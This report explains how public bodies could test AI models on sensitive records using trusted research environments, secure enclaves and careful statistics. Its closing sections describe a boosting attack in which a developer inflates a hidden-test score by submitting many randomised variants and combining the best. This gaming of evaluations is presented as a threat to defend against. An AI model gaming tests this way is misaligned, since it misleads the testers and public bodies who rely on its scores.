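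AITE's data providers could also have a conflict of interest. A company that supplied a dataset would know the answers, so NIST would need to bar the company's models from that test, or at least clearly mark their scores. The same applies to a health service that supplies patient records and develops models.

Governments do not always publish even the design of a test. The White House's cyber office refused to release key documents about a separate, voluntary framework for testing AI, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Truong and colleagues' answer depends on outsiders being able to read the test's design, so it would not help there. A legal duty to publish the design would be more reliable than a promise from the body running the test.

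## How would a model be tested inside a trusted research environment?

A trusted research environment (TRE) is a controlled computer system where approved researchers can analyse sensitive records but not remove them. The NHS medication study used one, and a public body could do the same. Closed models are much harder to test this way because their developers would have to hand over the weights. Some TREs also do not allow any language models.

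### The Five Safes

Many TREs follow a set of rules known as the Five Safes. *The Five Safes* phrases each rule as a question about data access, and each question has a counterpart in a model test.

| Rule | Usual question | In a model test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use of the data lawful, ethical and sensible? | Would the score help with a real decision, such as whether to buy the model? |
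| Safe people | Will the users handle the data properly? | The tester's staff get access, but the model's developer does not |
| Safe data | Could the data identify someone? | Staff remove names but keep the details the model needs |
| Safe settings | Does the system prevent misuse and mistakes? | The model runs without an internet connection |
| Safe outputs | Could the results identify someone? | Staff check scores and example answers before release |

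A patient's full medical history could identify them even without a name. A TRE applies its rules in combination, so it may still allow the history to be used if the system is tightly secured and staff check everything that leaves it.

TREs are common in the UK. DARE UK, a programme that develops systems for research on sensitive data, surveyed 63 organisations for its *UK Sensitive Data Research Infrastructure Landscape Review 2025* (2026), and 48 described themselves as TREs. The review found that the 63 organisations together support nearly 7,000 research projects a year.

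Health, tax and justice records are available through trusted research environments. OpenSAFELY covers GP records in England. Researchers write their analysis using made-up data, then the platform runs it on the real records, so they never browse a patient's file. The UK tax authority's Datalab gives approved researchers access to tax records with names removed. The Ministry of Justice's Data First programme has linked records from courts, prisons and probation in England and Wales for research in secure systems.

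Statistics Netherlands offers remote access to linked registers on income, health care and crime, and the teams in the PreFer birth competition used its data. In the United States, the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers hold restricted government data, some of it from tax returns and criminal justice records.

Most of these systems were built for statistics, so they contain coded fields rather than documents. Data First can show a defendant's charge and sentence but not the probation report the judge read. A court service that wanted to test a model on whole case files would first have to bring the documents into a TRE.

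### A test from application to release

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* describes a test that took place in a TRE run by the company GraphNet.

The researchers first submitted a data access request and a data protection impact assessment, which describes the risks to the people in the records and how the project will limit those risks. A local NHS group approved the study. Codes replaced patients' names, and the approved arrangements did not require each patient's consent. The organisations that controlled the data knew about the study and could exclude their patients.

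The researchers had access from 8 June to 8 November 2025. In August, two months into that period, OpenAI released the model they tested, and the clinician reviewed its answers in October and November. A public body that wanted to score new models as they came out would probably need a standing approval, because a separate application for each one could take months.

The tester next draws the sample. The researchers had a test set of 200,000 patients, of whom the prescribing safety rules flagged 8,326, or about 4%. A random sample of 300 would have included only about 12 flagged patients, so the researchers deliberately included 100. The tester must then reweight the results, as the IRS does with its random audits, before applying them to patients in general.

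The researchers also had to prepare the records by turning linked tables of codes into one chronological history per patient, in a form a language model could read. Doctors' letters would need more work because names and other identifying details can appear anywhere in the text. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) compared tools for removing such details from 3,650 hospital records in Oxford. The best tool found 95% of the 17,496 identifying words, so it would have left about 875 in place. A clinician working alone found 98.6%. Most of the names belonged to staff rather than patients, but a test on letters would still have to rely heavily on the locked system and the output checks.

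TRE staff would then import the model. They would download its weights outside the TRE and scan the files, since some file formats can run hidden code when a program opens them. They should also record a digital fingerprint of the files so that others can later confirm which version the staff tested.

The NHS researchers used two virtual machines (rented shares of a cloud company's computers) on Microsoft's Azure service. They prepared the records on one and ran the model on the other, which had two Nvidia H100 graphics processors (GPUs), using an open-source program called vLLM. The model could not consult prescribing guidelines or medical papers. A commercial product might be able to, so anyone testing one should import a copy of the guidelines along with the model.

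Models that act as agents need strict isolation. OpenAI (2026) said in its July 2026 statement on the Hugging Face incident that it was strengthening containment, monitoring and access controls.

Scoring also has to happen inside the TRE. The NHS researchers built a review app that ran there, so the clinician could read each patient's history and mark the model's answer without any data leaving. If a second model grades the answers, it must run there too.

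Finally, the tester asks to release the results, and TRE staff check them. This can take 7 to 10 working days at UK LLC, a TRE that links long-running British population studies to administrative records (UK LLC's *The Trusted Research Environment (TRE)* (2024)).

### How many records do experts need to review?

Experts' time limits the size of most tests, so a tester should work out in advance how many cases are enough. *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (Gondara, Simkin and Devji, 2024) describes a method for this from the cancer registry in British Columbia, Canada. Older software flags about 127,000 pathology reports a year as showing a tumour that the registry must record, and about 38,000 of these are false alarms. The registry now uses language models to separate the false alarms from the reports that do show such a tumour, and it audits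 the models' work.

The audit copies an equivalence trial, a clinical trial that tests whether two treatments work about equally well. Experts and models classify the same random sample of reports. The experts cannot see how a model classified a report, which avoids the anchoring problem in the NHS study. The registry calculates the number of reports as:

N = 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) ÷ δ)² × p × (1 − p)

Here δ is the largest acceptable gap in accuracy between the experts and the model, and p is the experts' expected accuracy. The two z values depend on how much risk the registry will accept of wrongly passing a bad model or wrongly failing a good one. The registry chose a gap of 2 percentage points, expected its experts to be right 98% of the time, and set both z values at 1.96:

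N = 2 × (3.92 ÷ 0.02)² × 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 1,506

The number of reports needed depends heavily on these choices. If the experts were right only 90% of the time, the same 2-point gap would require about 6,900 reports. Accepting a 5-point gap would cut that to about 1,100. These figures are a rough guide because the formula is designed for trials with two separate groups of patients. Here, the experts and the model read the same reports, and the registry treats the experts' answers as correct.

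The registry allows one minute per report, so the whole audit takes about 25 hours of expert time. It spreads the work over 12 monthly batches of about 126 reports. A GP record with 1,000 entries would take far longer to review, so a health service could struggle to run an audit of this size.

Before deployment, the model correctly classified 98% of the true cases and 90% of the false alarms in a set of reports kept out of its training. In the first audit, those figures fell to 85% and 70%. The registry had deliberately included many rare kinds of false alarm when it collected the reports, then split that collection into training and test sets. It had also tuned the model's decision thresholds to the collection. The model hadn't seen the test reports in training, but they didn't resemble the registry's everyday work. Testers who rely on a government's held-back records could overestimate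 a model's accuracy for the same reason.

The registry then trained simpler models on a random sample of 40,000 reports, and the results of the next audit agreed with the models' test scores. However, the audit samples only reports that the older software flagged, so it can't reveal tumours the software missed.

### What can leave the TRE?

An overall score from hundreds of patients is usually easy to release, but details about the model's errors can be harder. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) bars any table, chart or text with a count below 10, including zero. Results from a very accurate model will often break this rule because the model makes so few errors. The NHS model, for example, missed none of the 206 patients who had a problem. That study used a different TRE, but UK LLC's rule would prevent the release of a table showing 206 patients found and none missed.

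The same rule limits comparisons between groups. A health service may want to know whether a model makes more errors for older patients or for a particular ethnic group, but a small group may contain only three or four errors. The tester could combine groups or review more patients. Publishing only a percentage would not help if readers knew the group's size, because they could work out the count. Readers may also learn about one person by comparing scores from two nearly identical groups, so staff need to check new results against earlier releases.

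Example answers help readers understand a model's mistakes, but each one describes a real person. The NHS researchers published 45 short case descriptions. In one, the model recommended a blood thinner for a frail 83-year-old with an irregular heartbeat without first assessing the risk of bleeding. Many patients fit that description, but a rare disease or an unusual combination of medicines could identify someone. OpenSAFELY would not release such descriptions because its *Permitted Outputs Policy* allows only aggregated data with small numbers suppressed. A tester there could instead write fictional cases that show the same mistakes.

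Running a model does not change its weights, so staff can delete their copy after the test. Fine-tuning it on the records is riskier because the new weights may contain traces of them. HIC Services' *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*, from the University of Dundee, warns that an outsider might use membership inference to find out whose records a model was trained on.

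Several British projects are developing checks for models that researchers want to take out of a TRE. SACRO-ML (Clarke et al.) checks for signs that a trained model might reveal information about individuals. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 28 recommendations covering a project from design to release, each assigned to a role such as researcher or TRE operator. It also proposes sorting projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how severe a leak would be, and attacking a model as a test before releasing it. A public body that only wants a score could avoid most of this work by never fine-tuning the model, or by deleting any version it fine-tunes.

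### Which TREs accept language models?

Some British TREs allow language models, while others refuse them. GraphNet's TRE hosted the NHS study. HDR UK, the national institute for health data research, describes a project called PAIR that is building a reusable way to run language models on clinical records in a secure environment.

OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Methods Policy*, last updated in October 2025, bars language models and all other neural networks. Decisions about which methods to permit are based on the cost of computing, the difficulty of checking outputs, privacy risks, and support from patients, GPs and others. Researchers can ask for an exception, but the policy's example is a project that does not need to release the model's outputs or performance statistics. A test would need to release performance statistics, so an exception seems unlikely under the current policy.

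UK LLC has tightened its rules on AI models. In December 2025, it let researchers bring in pre-trained models if it approved their application (UK LLC, 2025). By May 2026, it had banned pre-trained models and model weights "under any circumstances" (UK LLC, 2026). Researchers may still use AI methods inside the environment, but any language model worth testing is pre-trained, so the ban rules out testing one there. UK LLC says it will review the policy and is likely to broaden it as it comes to understand the risks better.

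Much of the published guidance deals with models that researchers train on sensitive records and then want to take out. In a test, the model comes in and only scores leave, which should be easier to approve. TREs could write a separate rule for tests that bans fine-tuning and requires staff to scan the imported files, cut the model off from the internet and delete it afterwards.

### Computing power

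A TRE also needs suitable chips. In DARE UK's *Understanding the TRE landscape* (2025), 70% of the TREs surveyed offered GPUs or other computing designed for AI, up from less than half in 2023. But Hetherington and Abubakar (2026) say in *NHS Secure Data Environments, University Compute Infrastructure, and the UK's International Competitiveness* that most of the NHS's regional TREs lack the GPUs that modern AI research needs. Both can be true, because the survey also covered universities and national organisations, and a TRE with a single GPU could count as offering access.

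Hetherington and Abubakar say the regional TREs that have GPUs usually get them bundled with commercial cloud services, at 4 to 10 times the price of university-owned equipment. Their university, UCL, published the briefing and runs such equipment, so it has some interest in the comparison.

The NHS study's two H100 chips have about 160 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for the 120-billion-parameter model it tested. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each would take up about 670 gigabytes, more than four times as much. A TRE with modest equipment could therefore test only smaller models or compressed versions of larger ones, which may perform differently from the originals.

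One solution is to borrow part of a supercomputer. *FRIDGE* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes a British project that does this. The supercomputer's operator, in Cambridge or Bristol, isolates a group of computers from the internet and from the rest of the machine. It then hands control of them to an existing TRE, run by the Alan Turing Institute or King's College London. The TRE connects them to its own system through a secure tunnel. The records stay under the TRE's rules even though they are on another organisation's hardware.

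This arrangement relies partly on trust, because the supercomputer's operator is able to look at the records but has agreed not to. O'Reilly says this may not be enough protection for highly sensitive data. A follow-up project, TRUSTEE, is studying hardware that would hide the records from the operator.

### Closed models and cloud accounts

Open-weight models suit a trusted research environment because the tester can copy the weights in and then cut the connection. Some government departments already run models on their own systems for similar reasons. *Using self-hosted large language models (LLMs) securely in government* (2025), from the UK's trade department, says public AI tools could expose personal data or sensitive trade negotiations.

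Testing a closed model would normally require sending each record out of the TRE. The developer could instead install a copy of the model inside, but anyone with full control of the computer could then copy the weights.

Some closed models are also available through a customer's own cloud account. In 2024, Kuo and colleagues ran their comparison this way, from a virtual machine in the Oxford hospitals' Azure account. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most accurate of the five language models they tested. The three open-weight models did much worse, but they were very small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, so their performance is weak evidence about larger open-weight models.

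A cloud account can solve part of the problem, because the public body can choose where the data are processed and negotiate how long the provider keeps them. If the cloud company runs the model, the contract may also stop the model's developer from seeing the questions. The NHS study's TRE was already on Azure, so using a model on the same cloud would not have brought in a new company.

Using a hosted model would have changed who controlled the computer running the model. In the study, the researchers ran the model themselves on a machine inside the TRE. With a hosted model, the provider's software receives the full text of each record, so the logging problem remains unless the provider keeps its promises. The TRE would also need to open a connection to the model, which its rules may forbid.

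The score would also be harder to check. The tester can't take a fingerprint of weights it doesn't hold, so it must rely on the provider's word about which version it tested. The provider could also withdraw that version later, and then nobody could repeat the test.

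## How can a secret model be tested on secret records?

The model's owner and the public body holding the records can put the model and the records into a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer that neither of them can look into. In 2026 Google and several partners did this with a closed model and secret test questions. Nobody appears to have done it with a closed language model and patient or tax records. A public body that tried would still have to trust the chip makers and whoever houses the computer.

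The mutual privacy problem is that, without an enclave, either the record-holder must send out its files or the developer must hand over its weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say that, as far as they know, no outside tester has received a readable copy of a leading model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret. Some testers get weights for other work, such as studying a model's internal calculations, but they tend to have close ties to the developer.

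### How a secure enclave works

An enclave protects data from the computer's owner. Without one, a cloud company could read a customer's data while a program is using it, even if the customer encrypted the files on disk. The company could also run a different program from the one the customer requested and return false results. Trask and colleagues explain how an enclave makes both much harder.

At the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign statements. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the chips, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so an administrator who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

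As the machine starts up, each layer of software measures the next before handing control to it, from the firmware and operating system up to the program that runs the test. Measuring means calculating a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the code. The chip then signs a list of these fingerprints, and the signed list is the attestation.

A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to, so the software should have reproducible builds, meaning that its makers publish the source code and everyone who compiles it gets an identical file. A health service, or an expert it trusts, can then read the code, compile it and compare its fingerprint with the one in the attestation. The chip's built-in software is secret, so nobody outside Intel or AMD can check it this way, and both sides have to trust the manufacturer.

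Each side checks the attestation before sending any secret data. It first gives the enclave a random number that must appear in the signed attestation, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave created at startup. Each side uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that only this enclave can read. The developer then sends the weights, and the health service sends the records.

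The enclave runs the test only after both sides have approved the code. It sends the results to whichever side the two agreed should have them, then shuts down and destroys the memory key. Anything left on the disk is unreadable because its keys existed only in the protected memory. One side has to rent the machine, and renting it lets that side switch the enclave off but gives it no other privileges.

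Attestation shows only which program is running, so a program that copied every patient's file to the developer would pass the check if both sides had approved it. Somebody therefore has to read the code, but the developer may not want outsiders to read all of it, since a model's design can be a trade secret. PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, lets each side black out parts of its code. An accompanying tool checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers. These operations cannot send data anywhere.

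An enclave can also record which model the testers used by taking a fingerprint of its weights, which the testers never hold. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built such a system in *Attestable Audits* (2025). Its enclave publishes a signed statement linking the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data to the score. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that got that score, but only if the developer runs its public service in an enclave too. Otherwise the developer could submit one model for testing and sell another.

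### The double-blind pilot

Google announced its pilot of double-blind AI evaluations in August 2026. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) use "double-blind" to mean that the tester can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the test questions. The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, fast model in Google's Gemini family.

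AVERI, a non-profit that works on checking AI systems, ran the first test. It used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists more than 24,000 prompts per language, half of them public for practice and half private for official tests. The pilot's prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They were written to get a model to help with harms such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime.

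Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, which covered content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

The AVERI test ran on a machine rented from Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 chip, both running in their protected modes. Google sent the weights into the enclave. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff judge them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers in either test.

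The pilot shows that a large developer will put a closed model into an enclave with somebody else's secret questions. But Trask and colleagues give no scores, number of prompts, price or running time, so it is unclear how well the method would handle a large test. They put the slowdown at under 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia, not the pilot. All of them work for organisations that took part.

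The test had several disclosed gaps. Gemini's software included proprietary code that would have taken too much work to replace. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect everything that ran and that the approved-list check could not cover this code. The operating system's source code is public, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because Google's private signing keys go into them. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

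Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the enclave's attestation. This weakens the usual argument for trusting an enclave, which is that the cloud company and the chip maker are unlikely to conspire against a customer, because the cloud company was also the party that must not see the questions. Nothing suggests that Google looked, and AVERI was much better protected than it would have been using Google's ordinary service. A health service could improve on this by renting the enclave from a company with no stake in the model and having somebody else verify the attestation.

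### The 2024 forerunner and the NIST agreement

OpenMined tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the test in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The enclave used an H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud. Everyone could see the model's design, which a real developer might want to hide.

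The researchers mainly wanted to know how long it would take two organisations to agree on a test. With everyone on the same call, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run one. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was machine time, including moving the files and returning the results. Participants also said they had to deal with too much technical detail, and asked for something as simple as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure site.

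In 2026, Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review still delayed the work more than computing did. A public body planning to test many models could probably save time by agreeing on one contract and one test program in advance, so that only the developer's code would need review for each new test.

NIST's AI centre, CAISI, signed its research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST said the work would use PySyft and contribute to voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI systems, including how much they raise workers' productivity. No results seem to have come out by December 2026. NIST's news list for CAISI includes the signing but nothing produced under the agreement. It also includes evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but CAISI can test these open-weight models without an enclave.

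### Contracts, third parties and cryptography

In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) built a platform that supports several other ways to test a secret model on secret records, and they timed some of them on the same hardware. Their largest language model was the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and the timing runs used inputs of 100 tokens.

| Arrangement | Who receives what | Whom one must trust | Speed and cost |
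|---|---|---|---|
| Contract that forbids logging | The developer receives the records | The developer | The provider's usual speed and price |
| Trusted third party | A third party receives both | The third party | 0.053 seconds per question |
| Model sent to each record-holder | The record-holder receives the model | The record-holder, to protect the weights | Ordinary computing, repeated at every site |
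| Secure enclave | Nobody receives the other side's secret in readable form | The chip makers, whoever houses the machine, and the reviewers of the code | 0.054 seconds per question |
| Cryptographic computation | Nobody receives the other side's secret in readable form | Both sides, to follow the agreed procedure | 12.3 seconds per question |

Contracts are the easiest to arrange, and Isaac and colleagues say that contracts and no-logging systems have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. But a tester can't check that a provider has kept its promise, and a provider could leak the prompts by accident. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey that estimated researchers had exposed 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by testing the models through services whose terms allowed OpenAI to use the data. A no-logging contract would have forbidden that use, but the questions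 would still have reached OpenAI's computers.

Having a trusted third party run the test is nearly as simple. NIST plays this role in its face recognition tests. To test a leading language model, the third party would need very good security, because a thief who broke in could steal both the model's weights and the records.

MedPerf, a platform from MLCommons for testing medical AI, sends the model to each hospital. The hospital runs it on its own patients' records, which never leave. This suits health services, whose records are often spread among many organisations, and lets testers compare a model's performance in different places. But each hospital needs suitable computers and the developer's permission to run the model. According to Trask and colleagues, MedPerf has also tested encrypted medical imaging models inside an enclave in Google's cloud, so the developer doesn't have to show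 the model to the hospital.

Cryptographic computation doesn't require protected chips. Two computers, one for each side, exchange scrambled numbers to compute the model's answer together without either learning the other's data. EzPC, the version Rajore and colleagues tested, assumes that both sides follow the procedure and that everyone knows the model's design, though not its weights.

The drawback is the amount of data the computers must exchange. Testing Llama 2 on 5,153 short passages would have taken about 199,000 gigabytes of traffic, or nearly 39 gigabytes per passage, and each passage took about 230 times as long as on an unprotected machine. If time and traffic grew in proportion to length, a 10,000-token patient history would need around 20 minutes and almost 4,000 gigabytes. That could be tolerable for a few hundred patients and a small model, but the largest models have roughly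 a hundred or more times as many parameters.

### How large a model fits in an enclave?

Early enclaves were too slow and too small for most language models. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues had to use an enclave without a GPU, so they chose an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and compressed it to fit. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed copy on an unprotected GPU. At the prices they used, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a difference of about 48 times. Their headline figure of 21.7 times matches the price of using an ordinary processor without the enclave.

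GPUs with a protected mode have removed most of this slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with protection on and off, on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Protection reduced speed by about 1% to 3% when they configured the software well, and by 30% to 40% with standard software that had not been adapted. Both work for a confidential computing company, but they describe their set-up in detail and report the bad results along with the good ones.

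The loss of speed comes mainly from encrypting data as they move between chips, so it depends on the kind of test. A prescription check has a long input and a short answer, and this combination can make the loss large. With 32,000 tokens of input and 256 of output, one model lost 14.5% of its speed. Another lost only 1.9%, because Asad and Grunseid had divided it among the chips in a way that required less data to move between them. Either loss would hardly matter in a test on a few hundred patients.

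Memory is a tighter limit. The single H100 in the Gemini pilot has 80 gigabytes, half the combined memory of the two chips in the NHS medication study. Eight B200s together have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, so they could hold DeepSeek-R1 with plenty of working space left. The largest model that Asad and Grunseid ran had 397 billion parameters.

Trask and colleagues expect the leading models to need clusters of many machines, since some are growing beyond trillions of parameters. Protected clusters are harder to build. Asad and Grunseid explain that protected mode blocks the fast direct route between GPUs in different machines and forces the data through the main processors, but they did not measure how much this slows a model. According to the 2024 pilot's report, the timing of messages between chips could also reveal details about a model. For now, a developer with a very large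 model might have to submit a compressed or smaller version, and the score would apply only to that version.

### What attacks on the chips imply

Enclaves protect much better against remote attackers than against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack on current Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the attack requires physical access to the computer and equipment costing less than $1,000. An attacker could extract secret keys and forge attestations, including those for Nvidia's protected GPUs. The attacker could then pass off an unprotected computer as an enclave.

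Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, who did the research (*TEE.fail*, 2026), don't expect a quick fix, because Intel has told them that a software update can't change how current chips encrypt memory. They advise users to make sure they trust their cloud company.

A record-holder should therefore find out where the machine is as well as what software it runs. Chuang and colleagues describe two safeguards that some operators are adopting. Users can require proof that the machine is in a secure data centre, or accept attestations only from a list of chips known to be in safe places. In the Gemini pilot, the machine was in Google's own cloud, so AVERI had to trust the model's owner not to tamper with it. If a government kept the machine in its own building, the developer would have to trust the government with the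 weights. A data centre run by a company with no interest in the weights or the records would be easier for both sides to accept.

Enclaves can also have flaws that an attacker can exploit without touching the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes one that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. It allowed a malicious cloud company to read and change the memory of AMD's protected machines and to forge their attestations. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with updates. An attestation includes the version of the chip's built-in software, so a health service can refuse to send records to a machine running an outdated version.

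Running the same test on chips from several manufacturers would make the score harder to fake. Schnabl and colleagues point out that it would also make the records less safe, because an attacker could expose them by breaking any one enclave. For patient records, a single well-guarded machine is the better choice.

### From test prompts to patient and tax records

Leaked medical records can't be replaced with new ones, as leaked benchmark questions can, so a public body should use the enclave in addition to its usual protections. It would still remove names, send only the sample it needs and choose a host it would trust with ordinary confidential data.

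The records might not have to leave the trusted research environment. The NHS medication study ran its open-weight model on H100 chips in Microsoft's cloud, and Rajore and colleagues used the same type of chip in protected mode in the same cloud. A health service could set up an enclave within its existing environment and let a developer send encrypted weights into it. Microsoft would house the machine, so neither the health service nor the developer would have physical access to it. The arrangement would work less well for a model made by Microsoft or a close partner.

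The enclave could receive patients' histories without the answer key. In the pilot, AVERI's staff judged the model's decrypted answers themselves, and pharmacists could do the same inside the research environment. The developer should get only the agreed scores, because the model's answers would describe real patients. Even the scores would need checking before release.

This makes it harder for the developer to find out why its model failed. A low score might be due to a fault in how the software reads dates, for example, and the developer couldn't look at the file that caused it. PySyft lets each side supply a mock version of its data for the other to practise on. A health service could write fictional patient records in the same format as the real ones, so that the developer could fix such faults before the test.

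Code that nobody outside the developer has inspected is more worrying with medical records than with test prompts. AVERI could accept that risk for itself because a leak would mainly have harmed the benchmark, but a health service would be accepting it on behalf of patients. If a health service cannot inspect all of a model's software, it should at least insist on running the software in a sandbox, a closed compartment within the enclave. The sandbox should have no network connection and a single output channel, which returns the model's answers to the health service.

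Encrypting records does not transfer legal responsibility for them. Under UK and EU data protection law, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data remains responsible for them when it hires another company to process them. If an enclave failed, the health service would have to explain to patients and the regulator why it had relied on one. Intel and AMD have said that their products do not promise protection against physical attacks, so the health service would need a contract with the data centre that covers who may touch the machine and how quickly the company must report a break-in. Tax authorities often have separate secrecy laws too, and would need legal advice on whether sending an encrypted return to an enclave counts as disclosing it to the company that runs the machine.

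There is little practical experience to draw on. MedPerf's enclave test involved medical imaging models, not language models reading case notes. OpenMined's *Two Years In* describes what may be the closest project involving text. The project, approved under a US government programme that gives researchers access to computing, will use small language models in a protected environment to remove identifying details from medical text. This would test whether an enclave can handle clinical documents, but the project isn't meant to score a developer's secret model on them.

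## How often can the same records be reused before scores mislead?

A set of 10,000 records can probably support hundreds of ordinary tests with little harm to the scores. But a developer trying to exploit the scores could raise them by about seven points in 1,000 submissions without seeing any records. Sets of a few hundred records, which may be all that experts have time to review, can give misleading scores after far fewer tests.

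### Why a hidden test set wears out

Any sample of records differs a little from the population it came from. If a reserve of GP records happens to include an unusually high share of patients on blood thinners, a model that is good at spotting problems with blood thinners will score slightly higher on the reserve than on patients in general.

Statisticians can put a limit on this kind of luck, as long as nobody chose the models because of their scores. The usual tool is Hoeffding's bound. Suppose a tester has n records and k models, and developers finished all the models before anyone saw a score. There is then at least a 95% chance that every score falls within this distance of the model's true accuracy (ln is the natural logarithm):

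√(ln(2k ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2n)

For one model and 10,000 records, the margin is √(ln 40 ÷ 20,000) = 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. For 100 models, it is √(ln 4,000 ÷ 20,000) = 0.0204, or about 2.0 points. Because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models, even a million models would raise it only to 3.0 points.

The bound no longer applies once developers adjust their models to earlier scores and test again on the same records, which is called adaptive reuse. Suppose a team tests ten versions of its model, keeps the best one, tests ten variations on that, and so on. Some versions score well because they are better, and others because they happen to suit this sample. The team can't tell which is which, so it keeps both kinds of gain. In their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) explain that the worst-case error then grows much faster, in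 line with √(k ÷ n) instead of √(log k ÷ n).

### How to score 57% by guessing

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a "boosting attack" that comes close to this worst case. It works on any yes-or-no question, such as whether a tax return misreports income:

1. Submit 1,000 sets of answers to the 10,000 records, choosing every answer by tossing a coin.
2. Keep the sets that scored above 50%. There will be about 500.
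3. Answer each record again, this time with whatever most of the 500 sets say.

The scores of the coin-toss sets have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so most fall between 49% and 51%. The half that scored above 50% average about 50.4%, so about 252 of the 500 votes on each record are right on average, with a standard deviation of about 11 across records. The majority is right when more than 250 votes are right, which happens on about 57% of the records.

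The attacker has learned nothing about tax. On new returns, the same vote would be right half the time.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) also uses the sets that scored below 50%, after reversing all their answers. In this example, that would raise the apparent accuracy to about 60%.

| Use of the 10,000 records | Gap between score and truth |
|---|---|
| One model, tested once | Up to 1.4 points |
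| 100 models, all finished before the first test | Up to 2.0 points |
| 1,000 models, all finished before the first test | Up to 2.3 points |
| 1,000 sets of coin tosses, combined after scoring | About 7 points |
| The same, with low-scoring sets reversed | About 10 points |

### Could a developer do this with whole models?

Blum and Hardt had in mind competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants download the test questions and send back a list of answers. A developer who sends a model to a health service or tax authority never sees the records, but can still carry out the attack. The model can use a fixed formula to turn the text of each record into a number, then answer "yes" if the number is odd. Each different formula gives a new set of effectively random answers, and the final model can combine all the formulas that scored well by majority vote.

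A tester would soon notice models that score 50%, so a more careful developer could hide the guesses inside a good model. Suppose the model classifies 8,000 of the returns reliably but does no better than chance on the other 2,000. The developer could submit 1,000 versions that guess differently on only those 2,000, then combine the highest-scoring ones. This would add about 3 percentage points to the overall score.

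In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) tried a similar attack on four benchmarks for language models. Each submission was a random rule for sending each question to one of two models. After thousands of submissions, they combined the most successful rules by majority vote. Even when they saw a score only if it set a new record, in about half of the trials the final rule ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. They do not know how often ordinary development has the same effect.

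The main obstacle to the boosting attack is the number of submissions it needs. It takes roughly 36 to raise a score by the ordinary margin of error for a single test, whatever the size of the test set. NIST's limit for face recognition is one submission every four months, so 36 would take 12 years and 1,000 would take more than three centuries. Without a limit, a program could make them in days.

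Those 36 submissions would gain only 1.4 points on 10,000 records, but about 8 points on 277 patients, the number in the NHS medication study.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, an algorithm called the Ladder, gives developers a new score only when they clearly improve on the best one so far. The tester first chooses a step, such as one percentage point, and then handles each submission as follows:

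1. Score the model in private.
2. If the score beats the best published score by more than the step, publish it, rounded to the nearest step.
3. If not, publish the old best score again.

This withholds the information that the boosting attack needs, namely which of many guesses did slightly better than average. Blum and Hardt prove that, whatever developers do, the error in the best published score is of the order of (log k ÷ n) to the power 1/3. They prove this by counting the sequences of feedback that a developer could receive. With a step of five points, for example, the published score can rise only about 20 times, so there are relatively few such sequences. Each sequence determines the next model, and Hoeffding's bound can cover all of those models at once.

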